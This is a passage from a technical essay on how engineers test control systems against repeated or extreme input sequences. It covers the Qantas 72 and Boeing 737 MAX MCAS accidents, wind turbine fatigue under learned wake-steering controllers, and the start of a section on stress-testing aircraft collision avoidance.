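Eight days after the accident, Airbus instructed A330 crews to switch off an air data unit that showed the same warning signs. The crew in December 2008 followed this procedure.

Airbus then removed the hold from the software, because a shorter or longer hold would only have changed which spacing between spikes was dangerous. The new version still averages values 1 and 2, but it has more checks on whether the three values agree. It also monitors each angle for oscillation and rejects the unit for the rest of the flight if it finds a problem, so a series of short errors can now disqualify a unit even if each lasts less than a second. Airbus also examined how the height, duration and frequency of spikes affected the processing of other measurements. It found only minor weaknesses, all of which could arise only when one unit was already out of use, and it updated its guidance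 for system designers.

### The FAA's 2024 rule on safety assessments

The US regulator, the FAA, has since revised its own requirements for these assessments in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect on 26 September 2024. The rule makes the criteria more consistent across an airliner's systems, because modern systems are closely connected and separate rules can leave some hazards uncovered. It also sets a new limit on latent failures, which go undetected when they occur. Manufacturers must limit the likelihood of a catastrophe from two combined failures if either could remain hidden for more than one flight.

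This limit does not fit Flight 72 well. Airbus and EASA classed the pitch-down as hazardous, not catastrophic, and the air data unit had started to fail only two minutes earlier. The software flaw had been there since the aircraft entered service, but it was a design error, not the failure of a part that had once worked.

A new FAA section, 25.302, is more relevant. Like EASA's CS 25.302, it requires manufacturers to account for the loads that a failed system can put on the structure. It also requires them to assume that any single failure will occur, however improbable, which the European text does not state explicitly. A manufacturer could not leave a unit that sends repeated spikes out of those load calculations just because such failures are rare. It would still have to work out which sequences of false values the unit could send.

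The guidance published with the rule responds to an NTSB recommendation that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions in their safety assessments of new technology. Airbus had assumed that its algorithm could handle any problem in a single air data unit, but the ATSB found no evidence that Airbus had formally recorded this assumption. Recording it might have led a reviewer to ask for proof, but the ATSB doubts this would have helped, because Airbus believed it had already considered the relevant faults and would not necessarily have done more tests.

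## Boeing 737 MAX: repeated activation of automatic trim

The false readings on Qantas Flight 72 did harm only because of how they were spaced. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a constant sensor error was enough to cause harm, because the aircraft's software moved the trim again each time the pilots corrected it. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, investigated the Lion Air crash. Its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) and the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examine what Boeing had tested beforehand.

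### What MCAS did

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and at a high angle of attack they tend to push the nose further up. MCAS countered this by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail that carries the elevators. Pilots push or pull the control column to move the elevators, which pitch the aircraft. They then trim the aircraft by turning the whole stabilizer to an angle that holds the flight path without any force on the column. A switch on the control wheel does this electrically. The cockpit trim scale runs from 0, fully nose-down, to about 17 units of one degree each.

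MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the wing flaps retracted. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS ran in one flight control computer at a time and read only that computer's sensor. When the reading passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down at about 0.27° per second. The limit was 2.5° at low speed, which took about nine seconds to reach, and 0.65° at high speed. Once the reading fell far enough, MCAS moved the stabilizer back.

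Pilots could interrupt MCAS at any time with the trim switch, but doing so also reset the system. If the reading was still too high five seconds later, MCAS acted again, adding up to another 2.5°. According to KNKT, the design was based on the assumption that pilots who used the switch would bring the aircraft fully back into trim.

On other 737s, pulling back on the column stops the stabilizer from trimming nose-down. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled this cutoff whenever MCAS was active.

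### What Boeing tested

In late 2012, Boeing's pilots assessed unintended MCAS activation in a full-motion simulator. MCAS could then move the stabilizer by only 0.6°. The pilots dealt with a movement to that limit and with one lasting three seconds, in level flight and in a steadily tightening turn. Boeing rated both hazards "major", the third most serious of four levels. That rating did not require a fault tree or a failure mode and effects analysis, and KNKT thinks the latter could have exposed the dependence on a single sensor.

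In March 2016, Boeing raised the low-speed limit on automatic stabilizer movement from 0.6° to 2.5° but kept the same hazard rating. It considered high speed the critical case, and the limit there had barely changed. KNKT gives conflicting accounts of whether anyone tested the new limit in the simulator. One is that Boeing's pilots tried the larger movement at low speed and rated it "minor", the lowest level, and the other is that the simulator tests never included the full 2.5°.

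Boeing created the fault by moving the simulated stabilizer directly, at the rate and for the time that MCAS would have moved it, rather than by feeding MCAS a false angle of attack. The NTSB points out that this left out the other effects of a bad sensor, such as a false stall warning and disagreeing airspeed and altitude displays. The test also moved the stabilizer only once, whereas MCAS could move it again five seconds after the pilot had corrected it.

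Boeing had thought about repetition. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated unintended activation during development and judged it no worse than a single one, because they assumed the pilots would trim out each movement. Several further assumptions supported the rating:

- The pilots would quickly notice the moving trim wheel, the heavier column or the change in flight path.
- They would respond within three seconds and could hold the aircraft level with the column alone.
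- They would promptly trim away the force on the column.
- If the nose-down trim continued, they would recognise a runaway stabilizer and follow the memorised procedure, which includes switching off the trim motor.

These assumptions agreed with the FAA's flight-test guide, in which the agency told manufacturers to assume that a pilot would act immediately to reduce such forces, so that they would not last for any significant time.

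### Twenty-six activations in six and a half minutes

On Flight 610, the left sensor read about 21° higher than the right from the takeoff run onward. KNKT's tests suggest that a repair shop may have miscalibrated it. As the nose lifted, the captain's column began to shake, the warning for an approaching stall, and the airspeed and altitude displays soon disagreed. When the flaps were fully retracted, at 6:22:33 local time, MCAS ran for about ten seconds and moved the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The captain trimmed nose-up and had the flaps extended again, which kept MCAS from acting.

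The crew retracted the flaps again by 6:25:27. From then until the end of the recording, the flight recorder shows at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up trim inputs by the pilots.

The captain was flying during the first 21 of these activations. Up to the 22nd, the rounded durations in KNKT's timeline add up to about 96 seconds of nose-down trim by MCAS and about 125 seconds of nose-up trim by the pilots. The pilots needed more time because their switch moved the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did. In one correction, the captain took eight seconds to raise the trim from 4.67 to 6.27 units, or 0.2 units per second. At their respective rates, MCAS and the pilots each moved the stabilizer by about 25 units in total. The position after a correction fell only from 6.2 to 5.4 units in more than five minutes.

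At 6:30:48, the captain asked the first officer to take over. He did not mention how much trimming the aircraft needed, and the first officer had been busy with a checklist and the radio.

| Time | MCAS trims nose-down | First officer trims nose-up | Lowest recorded position | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.4 units | not given |
| 6:31:15 | 3 s | 1 s, then 4 s | 2.9 units | 65 lb |
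| 6:31:27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 units | 82 lb |
| 6:31:43 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 units | 93 lb |
| 6:31:53 | until the recording ends | none | not given | not given |

The rates roughly reproduce this decline. The first four activations lasted 23 seconds in total, and the first officer had trimmed for eight seconds before the stabilizer reached its lowest point. Starting from 5.4 units, that gives 5.4 − (23 × 0.27) + (8 × 0.2), or about 0.8 units, compared with the recorded 0.3. The pull on the column eventually reached 103 pounds, and the aircraft still descended. Certification rules allow no more than 75 pounds, and only for a short time with both hands.

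### Why one activation says little about a series

Every activation starts from the position in which the last correction left the stabilizer. If MCAS runs for m seconds and the pilot then trims for p seconds, the position s changes by this rule:

sₙ₊₁ = sₙ − 0.27m + 0.2p

The position holds steady only if p is about 1.35 times m. Undoing a full activation of 2.5° therefore takes 12.5 seconds of trimming. The table below shows the lowest position in each cycle, given a starting position of 5.4 units and assuming that every activation runs its full course at low speed.

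| Pilot's trimming after each activation | 1st activation | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | does not occur | does not occur |
| 3 seconds | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0 (the stop) |
| 6 seconds | 2.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 12.5 seconds | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

After one activation, all four pilots are in the same position, so a test that ends there cannot distinguish them. The pilot who trims for three seconds each time reaches the stop about 40 seconds after the first activation begins. Trimming too little is worse than not trimming at all, because a pilot who does not touch the switch does not reset MCAS and loses 2.5° only once. According to KNKT, a pilot can avoid reaching the stop either by no longer using the electric trim or by using it long enough to return fully to trim.

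The stabilizer stays where the last trim command left it. If every automatic activation is the same size and is followed by the same partial correction, the stabilizer moves nose-down by the same net amount each time until it reaches its stop. By contrast, loads on an aircraft's fin from repeated rudder reversals approach a ceiling, because damping, which the stabilizer lacks, removes energy from every swing.

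Boeing's reasoning holds for a pilot in the bottom row, who starts every cycle from the same position. It left open whether real crews would trim that fully, many times in a row, with alarms sounding. The captain of Flight 610 nearly did so for five minutes. According to preliminary data summarised by the NTSB, the captain of Ethiopian 302 only partly countered the first activation. He fully countered the second, but the shortfall from the first remained. The crew then apparently switched off the trim motor and had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before the crash, the recorder shows two very short electric trim inputs, so the motor was probably on again. Five seconds later MCAS activated once more, and the nose began to drop.

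In December 2018, KNKT, Boeing, the airline and the regulators tested repeated MCAS activations in Boeing's engineering simulator. Crews could control the aircraft as long as they countered MCAS with the trim switch. When they trimmed only briefly, as on the accident flight, the trim errors added up and they could not hold altitude with the column. After two full, uncorrected activations, one participant called the column "too heavy".

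### What the investigators criticised

KNKT thinks Boeing should have reconsidered the hazard rating for repeated activation, because repeated activations that pilots correct poorly increase their workload and the force on the column. It also compares the assumed pilot reactions with the recorded ones. At the first activation, the captain pulled on the column in less than two seconds but did not use the trim switch until MCAS had run for ten seconds. KNKT finds this understandable, because pilots react to the force they feel and pulling is the natural response.

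The runaway stabilizer procedure had worked on the aircraft's previous flight, when a different crew faced the same sensor fault. They needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem before they switched off the trim motor, and they landed safely. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise continuous nose-down trim, but MCAS stopped whenever they used the trim switch. The manuals did not mention MCAS. A software error had also disabled the alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors on aircraft without an optional display. Lion Air, like about 80 per cent of airlines, had not chosen the display.

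The NTSB focused on the alarms, concluding that Boeing did not adequately consider how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. It recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider these effects, and that the FAA develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that the available methods for assessing human error were not very satisfactory.

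More realistic alarms alone would not have exposed the whole problem, because a test with every alarm sounding could still have ended after one activation. Feeding a false angle of attack into the software and running the simulation for several minutes would have produced both the alarms and the repeated activations, even if the tester had not thought of repetition beforehand. The false reading would have to come from the sensor used by the computer in charge. In one of the December 2018 trials, the team put the error on the right side while the left computer was in charge, so nobody expected MCAS to activate.

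The choice of pilots also affects the result, because skilled test pilots who know the system might trim fully every time, and the aircraft would pass. A tester could cover more responses with a simulated pilot whose delays and trimming times vary from run to run. The rates above suggest that this search would find dangerous responses quickly, because corrections of three or six seconds bring the stabilizer to or near its stop by the third activation. The simulated pilot only shows which responses are dangerous, so the tester also needs ordinary airline pilots who do not know what is coming to learn how often real crews respond that way.

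### The redesign

After KNKT published its report, Boeing listed three changes to MCAS. Each breaks the sequence at a different point.

MCAS now acts only if both sensors agree, which prevents the first activation when one sensor is wrong. The readings differed by about 21° on Flight 610 and 59° on Ethiopian 302. With only two sensors, the software cannot identify the faulty one, so it must leave MCAS off when they disagree. The comparison does not protect against both sensors being wrong in the same way.

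Boeing also changed MCAS so that a false reading can activate it only once. The pilot's correction no longer triggers another nose-down command, so even a short correction now helps. The limit removes the second and third activations from every row of the table above.

The third change limits the total automatic trim to an amount the pilot can always overcome with the control column. The old limit of 2.5° applied to each activation separately, regardless of the stabilizer's position, so it did not limit the total. Under the new limit, a pilot who never touches the trim switch should still be able to keep the aircraft level, and safety no longer depends on how long the pilot trims.

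The FAA allowed the aircraft to return to service on 18 November 2020. *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, a document on the US Senate commerce committee's website, cites the FAA's review of six design issues, three of them specific to MCAS. The review concluded that Boeing's changes dealt with the issues effectively. The FAA's order also required pilot training on MCAS, including simulator sessions on its failures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020).

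Tests of the new software should still include sequences in which a sensor reading repeatedly rises above the threshold and falls back. If only one sensor does this, the comparison between the two sensors should keep MCAS off. If both do, the outcome depends on whether the software counts the repeated crossings as one event or several, and on whether the limit covers the total movement or each activation separately.

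## Wind turbines: fatigue under learned control

The trim commands on the two 737 MAX flights caused harm within minutes. Fatigue damage in a wind turbine builds up from much gentler inputs, repeated hundreds of millions of times over a design life of at least 20 years, and it can crack a blade or tower that never comes near its ultimate load. The controller affects how soon this happens because it changes how hard the wind pushes on the turbine. Researchers are now training controllers to raise a wind farm's output by turning some turbines partly away from the wind, which changes the loads on those turbines and on the ones behind them.

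### How a controller changes its own loads

A turbine's controller sets the generator torque and the blade pitch, the angle of the blades to the incoming wind. In light wind, it holds the blades at the angle that captures the most power. Above the rated wind speed, at which the generator reaches full power, it turns the blades to let part of the wind's energy pass through the rotor. The wind's push on the rotor is therefore greatest near the rated speed and falls in stronger wind.

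On a floating turbine, this response can make the motion worse. When the platform leans into the wind, the rotor meets faster air. A controller designed only to hold power constant then turns the blades to let more wind through. This reduces the thrust that would have slowed the lean, so the platform rocks further. The controller in *Data-Driven Modeling Approaches for Optimal Control and Control Co-Design* (2025) counters this by adding a blade-pitch correction proportional to the acceleration of the tower top.

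Since the loads depend on the controller, engineers can't test every controller against a single load recording. In *Nonlinear Fault Tolerant Control of Wind Turbine Pitch Systems* (2026), researchers instead simulated a turbine with each controller in random wind around the rated speed and recorded the pitch commands and wind loads. They then replayed each recording on the full-scale pitch system of a 3 MW turbine, using an extra hydraulic cylinder to apply the loads. This tests real hardware but opens the loop, because the recorded load stays the same even if the real blade lags behind the simulated one.

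A wind-farm controller can also set the yaw, the angle between the rotor and the wind direction. Every turbine leaves a wake of slower, more turbulent air. *WFCRL* (Bizon Monroc, Bušić and colleagues, 2025), which presents a set of simulated wind farms for training controllers, cites estimates that wakes reduce the power of large offshore farms by 10 to 20 per cent and raise fatigue loads on downwind turbines by 5 to 15 per cent. Most farms use greedy control, in which each turbine faces the wind and maximises its own output. In wake steering, a front turbine turns partly away from the wind, which lowers its own output but pushes its wake to one side so that the turbines behind produce more. But if the wake covers only half of the next rotor, each blade passes between fast and slow air on every turn.

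### The design load cases

The international standard for turbine design, IEC 61400-1, lists design load cases, each of which combines a type of wind with an operating state and sometimes a fault. *Design Load Basis for onshore turbines* (Hansen, Thomsen and colleagues, 2015) turns the standard's third edition into a full list of simulations for the Technical University of Denmark (DTU). The list has 1,880 entries and covers 259 hours of operation, about 0.15 per cent of a 20-year life. The table shows the cases that matter most here.

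| Case | Wind | Event | Purpose | Load factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Normal turbulence | Ordinary production | Fatigue | 1.0 |
| 1.3 | Extreme turbulence | Ordinary production | Highest load | 1.35 |
| 1.4 | Gust with a change of direction | Ordinary production | Highest load | 1.35 |
| 2.1 | Normal turbulence | Loss of the grid connection | Highest load | 1.35 |
| 2.2 | Normal turbulence | Pitch or yaw failure | Highest load | 1.1 |
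| 2.3 | Extreme operating gust | Loss of the grid connection during the gust | Highest load | 1.1 |
| 2.4 | Normal turbulence | Yaw error of 20° | Fatigue | 1.0 |

The load factor is the safety factor on the calculated load, and it is lower for abnormal events because they are rarer.

Case 2.3 is a scripted input sequence. *Probabilistic Design Methods for Gust-Based Loads on Wind Turbines* (2024) gives the standard's equation for the wind speed V at hub height during the gust:

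V(t) = V₀ − 0.37 × G × sin(3πt/T) × (1 − cos(2πt/T)), with T = 10.5 seconds

V₀ is the wind speed before the gust, and G sets the gust's size according to the site's turbulence and the rotor's diameter. For a 126-metre rotor in a 25 m/s wind, with a reference turbulence intensity of 16 per cent, G is about 9.9 m/s. The wind drops to about 22 m/s, climbs to 32 m/s in less than three seconds, then drops again and returns to 25 m/s.

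When the grid connection fails, the generator stops resisting the rotor, which speeds up until the overspeed protection shuts the turbine down. The standard requires the designer to time the failure for the worst load. The certification body DNV names three moments in the gust, which are the lowest wind speed, the steepest rise and the peak. Simulating each at three wind speeds takes nine runs. DNV bases the timing on the shape of the gust, whereas NHTSA's Fishhook test bases it on the vehicle's own response.

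How strong the gust should be depends on how often the fault occurs. If a turbine has λ faults a year and the designer wants the combination that occurs once in 50 years, the wind conditions should be ones that the site exceeds for a fraction P of the time, where

P = 1 / (λ × 50)

One fault a year gives 2 per cent, and ten faults a year give 0.2 per cent. The lower percentage corresponds to a stronger gust. The formula assumes that faults and gusts are independent, but storms also bring down power lines, so faults and strong gusts may coincide more often than the formula predicts.

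The standard now offers an alternative to the scripted gust. The designer simulates the fault 12 times at each wind speed in normal turbulence, records the highest load after each fault, takes the mean plus three standard deviations, and applies the full load factor of 1.35. *Probabilistic Design Methods* compared these approaches for the tower base of one 5 MW turbine and found that each made the tower more reliable than the target requires. Bierbooms and Veldkamp, in *Probabilistic treatment of IEC 61400-1 standard based extreme wind events*, corrected the procedure behind the scripted gusts and obtained larger ones. Designing the 5 MW turbine's tower for a larger gust would only add to its existing margin, but this may not hold for blades or other turbines.

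The fault cases cover only failures that somebody has listed. Hansen and colleagues include a pitch runaway, a blade stuck at its minimum angle and a turbine facing the wrong way, and leave the designer to add faults of particular sensors. The fourth edition of the IEC standard, *Wind energy generation systems* (2019), has a separate section on control system failures, including those with a common cause, and revises cases 2.1 and 2.2.

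Designers estimate fatigue from simulations of ordinary operation. For normal production, DTU's list calls for ten-minute simulations at 12 wind speeds, with six random turbulence fields for each of three yaw errors. The designer scales up the resulting three hours per wind speed to the time the turbine will spend at that speed over its life. If a speed occurs 10 per cent of the time, every load cycle in those three hours counts nearly 6,000 times over 20 years. Start-ups depend on even fewer runs. The list assumes 1,000 a year at the lowest operating wind speed and represents them all by one simulation in steady wind. That is reasonable for a controller that always starts the turbine in the same way, but a learned controller whose start-ups vary would need many more runs.

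### From a load record to a damage figure

To turn such a simulation into an estimate of fatigue damage, engineers begin with the stress-life curve. They load samples of a material up and down by a constant amount, the range S, until the samples break, and count the cycles N. On logarithmic scales the results lie roughly on a straight line, so

N = C / Sᵐ

C is a constant for the material, and the slope exponent m is about 4 for steel and about 10 for the composites in turbine blades. Doubling the range shortens the life of the steel by a factor of 16 and that of the composite by a factor of 1,024.

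Real load records are irregular, so engineers use rainflow counting to extract cycles from them. They first reduce the record to its turning points, the peaks and troughs. They then look at four turning points in a row, which make three swings. If the middle swing is no larger than either of the other two, they count it as one cycle, delete its two points and continue with the rest. The example below starts from nine turning points.

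| Cycle counted | Size | Turning points left |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | – | 0, 5, 3, 8, 2, 6, 4, 7, 0 |
| 5 to 3 and back | 2 | 0, 8, 2, 6, 4, 7, 0 |
| 6 to 4 and back | 2 | 0, 8, 2, 7, 0 |
| 2 to 7 and back | 5 | 0, 8, 0 |
| 0 to 8 and back | 8 | none |

The largest cycle has a size of 8, although no single swing in the record is larger than 7. The load dips briefly on its way from 0 to 8, but the whole rise still counts as one climb. Someone who counted each swing separately as half a cycle would miss this cycle and, for a composite, would calculate only about a sixth of the damage.

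The Palmgren-Miner sum, or Miner's sum, then adds up the damage. If a part would survive N₁ cycles of one size and meets n₁ of them, it has used up the fraction n₁/N₁ of its life. Adding the fractions for all sizes gives

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + n₃/N₃ + …

and the rule predicts failure when D reaches 1.

The damage-equivalent load expresses the same damage as one constant range, repeated for a chosen number of cycles, Nᵣ:

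DEL = ((n₁S₁ᵐ + n₂S₂ᵐ + n₃S₃ᵐ + …) / Nᵣ)^(1/m)

Engineers often set Nᵣ to one cycle per second, or 600 for a ten-minute record. For the four cycles above, with Nᵣ = 4, the damage-equivalent load is 5.9 for steel and 7.0 for a composite. A higher exponent brings the damage-equivalent load closer to the largest cycle.

### A hundred large cycles among a million

Suppose a part has undergone a million cycles of size 1, and a new controller adds 100 cycles of size 4. A cycle of size S does damage proportional to Sᵐ, so we can use the damage from a cycle of size 1 as the unit.

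| | Steel (m = 4) | Blade composite (m = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from a million cycles of size 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Damage from one cycle of size 4 | 256 | 1,048,576 |
| Damage from 100 cycles of size 4 | 25,600 | 104,857,600 |
| Added damage, compared with the original | 2.6% | about 105 times |
| Rise in damage-equivalent load | 0.6% | 59% |

The new large cycles add little damage to the steel, but just one of them damages the composite more than the million small cycles combined. If the composite could survive 10 million small cycles, the first million would use a tenth of its life, and Miner's sum would predict failure during the ninth large cycle.

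This makes short simulations unreliable for blades. Suppose the load cycles once a second and, as in the example, about one cycle in 10,000 is large. Three hours of simulation, the amount DTU lists for each wind speed, contain 10,800 cycles. If the large cycles occur at random, there is a 34 per cent chance that none falls in those three hours, and the engineer then misses 99 per cent of the blade's fatigue damage. Rare loads can therefore cause most of a blade's fatigue damage, as well as break it outright.

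A small percentage rise in damage-equivalent load also shortens a part's fatigue life by a much larger percentage. The next table shows this effect, assuming the rise lasts as long as the part is in use.

| Rise in damage-equivalent load | Life left, steel | Life left, blade composite |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 39% |
| 20% | 48% | 16% |
| 30% | 35% | 7% |

### The objection that order matters

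Miner's sum is the same whether the 100 large cycles come before the million small ones, after them or in between, but the order affects how long real metal lasts. A fatigue crack grows slightly with each cycle. A rare overload stretches the metal just ahead of the crack, and when the load comes off, the surrounding metal squeezes the stretched zone. This holds the crack partly closed, so it grows more slowly during the smaller cycles that follow, sometimes for thousands of them. A part that is occasionally overloaded can therefore last longer than Miner's sum predicts.

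Engineers who test a complete aircraft structure for fatigue cut off the highest loads that any aircraft in the fleet might meet. Those loads could slow the growth of cracks, which would make the result too optimistic for the many aircraft that never meet them. A more extreme input can therefore make this test easier to pass, whereas it makes most tests in this field harder.

The order of loads can also shorten a part's life. Large early cycles may start a crack in steel, and small cycles that would not have harmed uncracked metal can then extend it. An overload can slow crack growth, but a strong load in the opposite direction can cancel this benefit. In composites, damage spreads as many small cracks and separating layers, so a blade designer cannot count on an overload to slow it.

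Engineers still use Miner's sum because it needs only simple material tests and gives one figure per controller. When they compare two controllers on the same turbine in the same wind, much of the error affects both figures alike. The comparison is least reliable when only one controller causes rare large cycles, because the order of the cycles matters most in that case.

### Training a wind farm to respect a load limit

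Åstrand, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Load constrained wind farm flow control through multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained a wake-steering controller under a limit on fatigue load. Working at DTU, they simulated a row of three turbines with the wind blowing straight along it. A separate neural network steered each turbine. Every ten seconds, the network received the farm's average wind speed and direction, its own turbine's yaw angle, and recent averages of all three. It could then turn the turbine by up to 0.25° per second, to at most 30° either side of the wind.

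The networks were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. All three had the same reward, the farm's percentage gain in power over greedy control minus a penalty for excess load. The load was the damage-equivalent load of the bending moment at the blade root, in the direction the wind bends the blade. The penalty applied when the highest value on any turbine over a ten-minute window exceeded the highest value under greedy control by more than 10, 20 or 30 per cent. A fourth version had no limit.

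Rainflow counting would have been slow and awkward inside the training loop, so another neural network estimated the loads. The researchers' colleagues had trained it on detailed simulations of a 2.3 MW turbine. Its inputs were the yaw angle and ten-minute averages of wind speed and turbulence in four sectors of the rotor.

The researchers trained the networks on 60 random turbulence fields, running 15 simulations in parallel, and repeated the training with six random seeds. After about 30,000 steps, the penalty had dropped to zero for every version except the one with the 10 per cent limit. They then chose one set of networks for each limit, tested it for 3,000 seconds in a single new turbulence field, and excluded the first 1,000 seconds from the load assessment.

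| Load limit | Average power in the test | Blade-root load in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | Above greedy control, and the highest trend | Clear increase on the second turbine |
| 30% | Above greedy control | Smaller increase than with no limit |
| 20% | Above greedy control, but lower than with the 10% limit | Smaller increase than with no limit |
| 10% | Above greedy control and above the 20% version | Fluctuated around the limit and exceeded it |

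Åstrand and colleagues plot the power gains as curves without giving percentages. They describe the 20 and 30 per cent versions as attempting to stay below their limits, which does not establish that they always did. The front turbine's load was lower than under greedy control, because turning a rotor can reduce or increase the load on its blades, depending on the direction.

For the strictest limit, the test does not support the study's conclusion that the method enforces compliance. The controller's design helps explain why. The load estimate affected only the reward during training, and none of the networks' inputs measures load. A trained network therefore can't detect that it has exceeded its limit, or correct itself in turbulence that loads the blades more than the training fields did. Because the limit is only a penalty in the reward, the controller may also exceed it when the extra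 power adds more to the reward than the penalty subtracts. The researchers also set a floor of −10 on the total reward to keep the training stable, so beyond that point a worse violation brings no further penalty.

The limit applies to the highest load anywhere in the farm, relative to the highest under greedy control, so the load on a single turbine can rise by more than the limit. Suppose greedy control gives three turbines loads of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.8. Under a 10 per cent limit, any of them may rise to 1.1. For the second and third turbines, that is a 37.5 per cent increase, which would do about 24 times the damage to a composite. But no turbine would steer all the time, because steering helps only when one turbine stands in another's wake. If a turbine's load rose by 30 per cent for 5 per cent of its life, its blades would wear out about 64 per cent faster, compared with 8 per cent faster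 if the load rose by 10 per cent for the same time.

A test in one turbulence field is also very little evidence. As with random testing in general, a single run without a violation shows, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the violation rate is below 95 per cent. Åstrand and colleagues call for tests in more turbulence fields. They also point out that the ten-minute averages may filter out the effect of a turbine that keeps turning back and forth, and suggest using rainflow counting in the evaluation. That would be a valuable check, since the same network estimated the loads in both training and testing. Training a controller against an estimate tends to lead it into situations where the estimate is too low, and a test that relies on the same estimate can't reveal them.

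### Other learned controllers

Most other recent studies of learned farm control treat load more simply or leave it out. Nilsen, Quick and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control via Expert Demonstrations*, trained a controller for four turbines and rewarded it only for power. Before training, it produced about 12 per cent less power than greedy control. Training it first on a conventional optimiser's choices removed almost all of this initial loss. After 500,000 steps, the controller gained just over 6 per cent on average, compared with 5.96 per cent for a conventional table of the best yaw angles. Accounting for blade wear could easily erase this small advantage, but the simulation could not measure wear because it represented each turbine only by its power and thrust.

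Su, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control*, tested a controller trained entirely on logged data, without a simulator, in a wind tunnel with three model turbines. In wind that followed direction changes recorded in the field, it gained about 10 per cent over greedy control, roughly the same as a table calibrated on measured data. The reward penalised the yaw angle as a stand-in for structural load. This penalty is the same for both yaw directions, although the load can rise or fall depending on the direction. Su and colleagues also penalised large differences between the controller's responses to nearly identical measurements, because an earlier version kept changing its yaw commands. This second penalty reduces the demand on the slow yaw drive and probably reduces load cycles too.

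Bizon Monroc and colleagues include a load penalty in their simulated farms, but it does not measure fatigue either. In FAST.Farm, their more detailed simulator, the penalty adds up the strength of the bending moments on the blades at each instant. A blade under a steady moment of 10 would receive twice the average penalty of a blade whose moment swings evenly between 0 and 10, yet only the second goes through any load cycles. A separate rule, which allows each turbine to spend at most 10 per cent of its time turning, is more relevant to fatigue. The study also found a gap between simulators, as controllers trained in a simple one with constant wakes had trouble with the noisier measurements in FAST.Farm, where wakes move and take time to reach the next turbine.

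*Noise Steering* (2026) adds limits on wind farm noise. The researchers trained their controller in the same simple simulator, then tested it in FAST.Farm in constant and turbulent wind. *Data-Driven Surrogate-Model for Real-Time Loads Prediction in Floating Wind Farms* (2026) presents a model that estimates damage-equivalent loads on floating turbines fast enough for a controller to use while running. A farm controller that received these estimates could at least react when the load approached its limit.

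On single turbines, some researchers build fatigue into a predictive controller, which calculates several seconds ahead and picks the best series of commands. Khalili-Amirabadi, Jalaeian-Farimani and Ghane (2026) review this work in *Model Predictive Control of Wind Turbines*. They describe a controller by Loew and Bottasso that runs rainflow counting during operation and keeps a history of past stress, because the damage a command does depends on what came before. If the load on a blade has peaked at 8 since it was last at 0, letting it fall back to 0 completes a cycle of 8. If it has peaked at only 5, the same return to 0 completes a cycle of 5 and does less than a hundredth of the damage. In newer work covered by the review, Anand and Bottasso let the controller learn a correction to its model of the turbine while still accounting for fatigue. The controller still calculates its commands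 explicitly, so an engineer can inspect how it weighs power against wear.

### Which studies tested gusts or faults

| Study | Restraint besides power | Wind in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Åstrand and colleagues | Estimated fatigue load at the blade root | One new field of ordinary turbulence |
| Nilsen and colleagues | None | Six new fields of ordinary turbulence, 28 combinations of speed and direction |
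| Su and colleagues | Penalty on yaw angle | Wind tunnel, recorded changes of direction |
| Bizon Monroc and colleagues | Load penalty, limit on turning time | Constant wind and a range of typical speeds and directions |
| *Noise Steering* | Noise limits | Constant and turbulent wind |

None of these conditions is an extreme gust or a fault. Work on faults mainly concerns the control of single turbines. For example, Khalili-Amirabadi and colleagues describe a predictive controller by Thiery and others that compensates for failures on a floating turbine by pitching each blade separately.

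The omission is defensible because the turbine's own controller and overspeed protection have to deal with the gust, and wake steering leaves both in place. A farm controller issues a yaw command only every ten seconds, and the standard's gust lasts 10.5 seconds. But the farm controller sets the direction the turbine faces when the gust arrives. At 0.25° per second, a turbine turned 30° away from the wind needs two minutes to face it again, more than ten times as long as the gust.

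The standard load cases do not cover deliberate yaw misalignment well. DTU's list includes yaw errors of up to 10° in normal production. It treats an error of 20° as a yaw-control failure lasting 50 hours a year, and its case combining a gust with grid loss assumes no yaw error. A wake-steering controller may deliberately turn a turbine up to 30° away from the wind for as long as the wind direction makes it worthwhile, so the turbine could spend much of its life in a state that its designers treated as a brief fault.

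An engineer could close part of this gap by repeating the nine simulations of gust and grid loss at seven yaw angles, from −30° to 30° in steps of 10°. These 63 runs of 100 seconds each would take less than two hours of simulated time. The fatigue cases need more work, because the engineer has to run the learned controller in a simulator that models the bending of blades and tower, count the load cycles by rainflow, and use enough turbulence fields to include the rare large cycles. All these tests would still use wind chosen in advance. A learned adversary, like those researchers use on walking robots, could instead search for changes in wind direction that lead the controller to turn a turbine far from the wind just before a gust.

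## Aircraft collision avoidance: searching for the most likely failure

While the FAA was developing a new collision avoidance system for airliners, researchers let a program choose the test inputs rather than listing them in advance as wind turbine designers do. The program looked for the most probable pilot manoeuvres that would bring aircraft dangerously close together. Researchers have also used this method, called adaptive stress testing, on cars and ships.

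### What ACAS X does

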